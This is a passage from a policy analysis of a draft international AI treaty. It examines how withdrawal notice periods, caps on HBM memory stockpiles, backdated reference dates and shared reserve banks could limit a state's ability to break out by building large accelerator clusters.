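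Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period for the MIRI draft, the same as in the Outer Space Treaty and about four times the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They acknowledge that requiring the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* states that many of its numbers are best guesses and need further study.

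A 12-month notice period gives little protection if the state has a usable stockpile and stops cooperating. In the example, a government that seized its six-month reserve on the day it gave notice could have 100,000 accelerators after 3.2 months, 8.8 months before the notice period ended.

A notice period could help a state build a stockpile. A state that kept receiving memory for licensed production throughout the year of notice, but packaged none of it, would end with 1.07 million stacks, enough for the whole 100,000-accelerator cluster. An agreement should therefore stop deliveries of parts as soon as a state gives notice, except for small lots for production that inspectors are watching. It should also list loose memory, dies and substrates among the assets the state must surrender.

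Scher and colleagues mention two other barriers that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to permanently shut the clusters down, but these would not affect memory in a warehouse. Alternatively, new AI chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries. Such locks would make a memory stockpile much less useful to a state that depended on foreign dies, but a state with its own fabs could make dies without the locks.

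### Buying before the cap applies

Negotiations over a cap would give everyone notice and time to buy early, as the one-month grace period did in 2024, and treaty talks would probably be public for much longer than a month. If the state in the example doubled its purchases for nine months before the cap applied, it would gain 800,000 stacks, more than the 622,000 it would need to save the full 3.7 months in the earlier calculation.

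Requiring states to declare their stocks at the outset would give inspectors a starting figure and make a false statement a violation. Iran had to provide such an inventory for rotor tubes and bellows. But a declaration does not reduce stocks, and a state might report only half of what it owned.

Backdating the limit would reduce the incentive to buy early. The agreement could set a reference date before the talks became public and require states to surrender any stock they had added since then. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, based its first limits on 1986 levels, so a country could not gain a larger allowance by producing more during the final negotiations.

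A reference date would not help with memory that a state bought earlier. Setting the allowance at past holdings would reward whoever had stockpiled first, and would depend on reliable records from a time when nobody had to keep them. Negotiators should use the date to identify recent purchases and apply the same cap formula to everyone.

A company that had bought too much memory would lose less by declaring it honestly if the excess went into custody. The company would still own the sealed stacks and could use them gradually in place of new deliveries. The 800,000 extra stacks would last nine months at the licensed rate. A stock as large as the 13 million that China reportedly acquired would last 12 years, by which time most of it would be obsolete. For stocks of that size, the other parties might have to buy the excess or pay for its destruction.

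These measures would mainly prevent companies and governments from openly building up stocks before a known deadline. That would remove much of the problem, because the Chinese purchases of 2024 were largely legal. None of the measures would catch a state that bought memory secretly and did not declare it.

### Reserves against an embargo

A state that has been embargoed has a good reason to refuse a cap on its stocks. Within a few weeks in late 2024, China lost access to TSMC's advanced AI chips and then to most foreign HBM. If it held only a four-week reserve, another such ban would stop its packaging plants after about a month. The countries asking China to keep a small reserve would also control the memory supply, so complying would make it easier for its rivals to coerce it.

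Iran's experience strengthens this objection. Iran gave up almost all its enriched uranium, and the United States then left the deal while the IAEA was still finding Iran in compliance. A government considering a cap on chip parts could reasonably ask what would happen if it surrendered its reserve and the other side broke its promise.

One option is to guarantee supply. The other powers promised to provide fuel material for Iran's research reactor for as long as it operated if Iran could not buy the material commercially. Iran was to give notice about two years before its reserve ran out, so that new material could arrive six months before that date. Memory suppliers could similarly promise to deliver enough HBM for licensed production, with notice periods based on how long new stacks take to make.

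Such a promise would protect a state from a factory fire or a quarrel with one company. It would protect it less from a government that ordered its companies to stop deliveries, since that government would already be willing to break the agreement.

A shared reserve would be more reliable because the parts would already exist. The IAEA has a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot obtain fuel elsewhere. A similar bank for memory could hold six months' supply, or 533,000 stacks, in a neutral country and release 89,000 a month to a state that had lost its supplier but was obeying the agreement. The stacks would cost $75 million at the 2024 price of about $140 each, or $2.1 billion at the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for newer memory in 2026.

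The bank would have to keep memory that fits each member's accelerators and replace it as designs change. It would also need a release rule that no rival could block. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so China might need American approval to obtain its own reserve. Releases should instead be automatic unless inspectors report a violation. Even then, the host country could give in to pressure, or a powerful state could stop the shipment.

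A reserve at home would solve these problems, but the owner could also use it to break out. Limiting packaging capacity would partly resolve this conflict. With packaging held to 22,200 starts a month, the state in the example could keep six months of memory at home and would still need six months to build 100,000 accelerators. It could survive a long embargo without being able to break out faster, provided it had no hidden packaging lines. A state that expects its suppliers to join an embargo together would probably find this more acceptable than a four-week cap.
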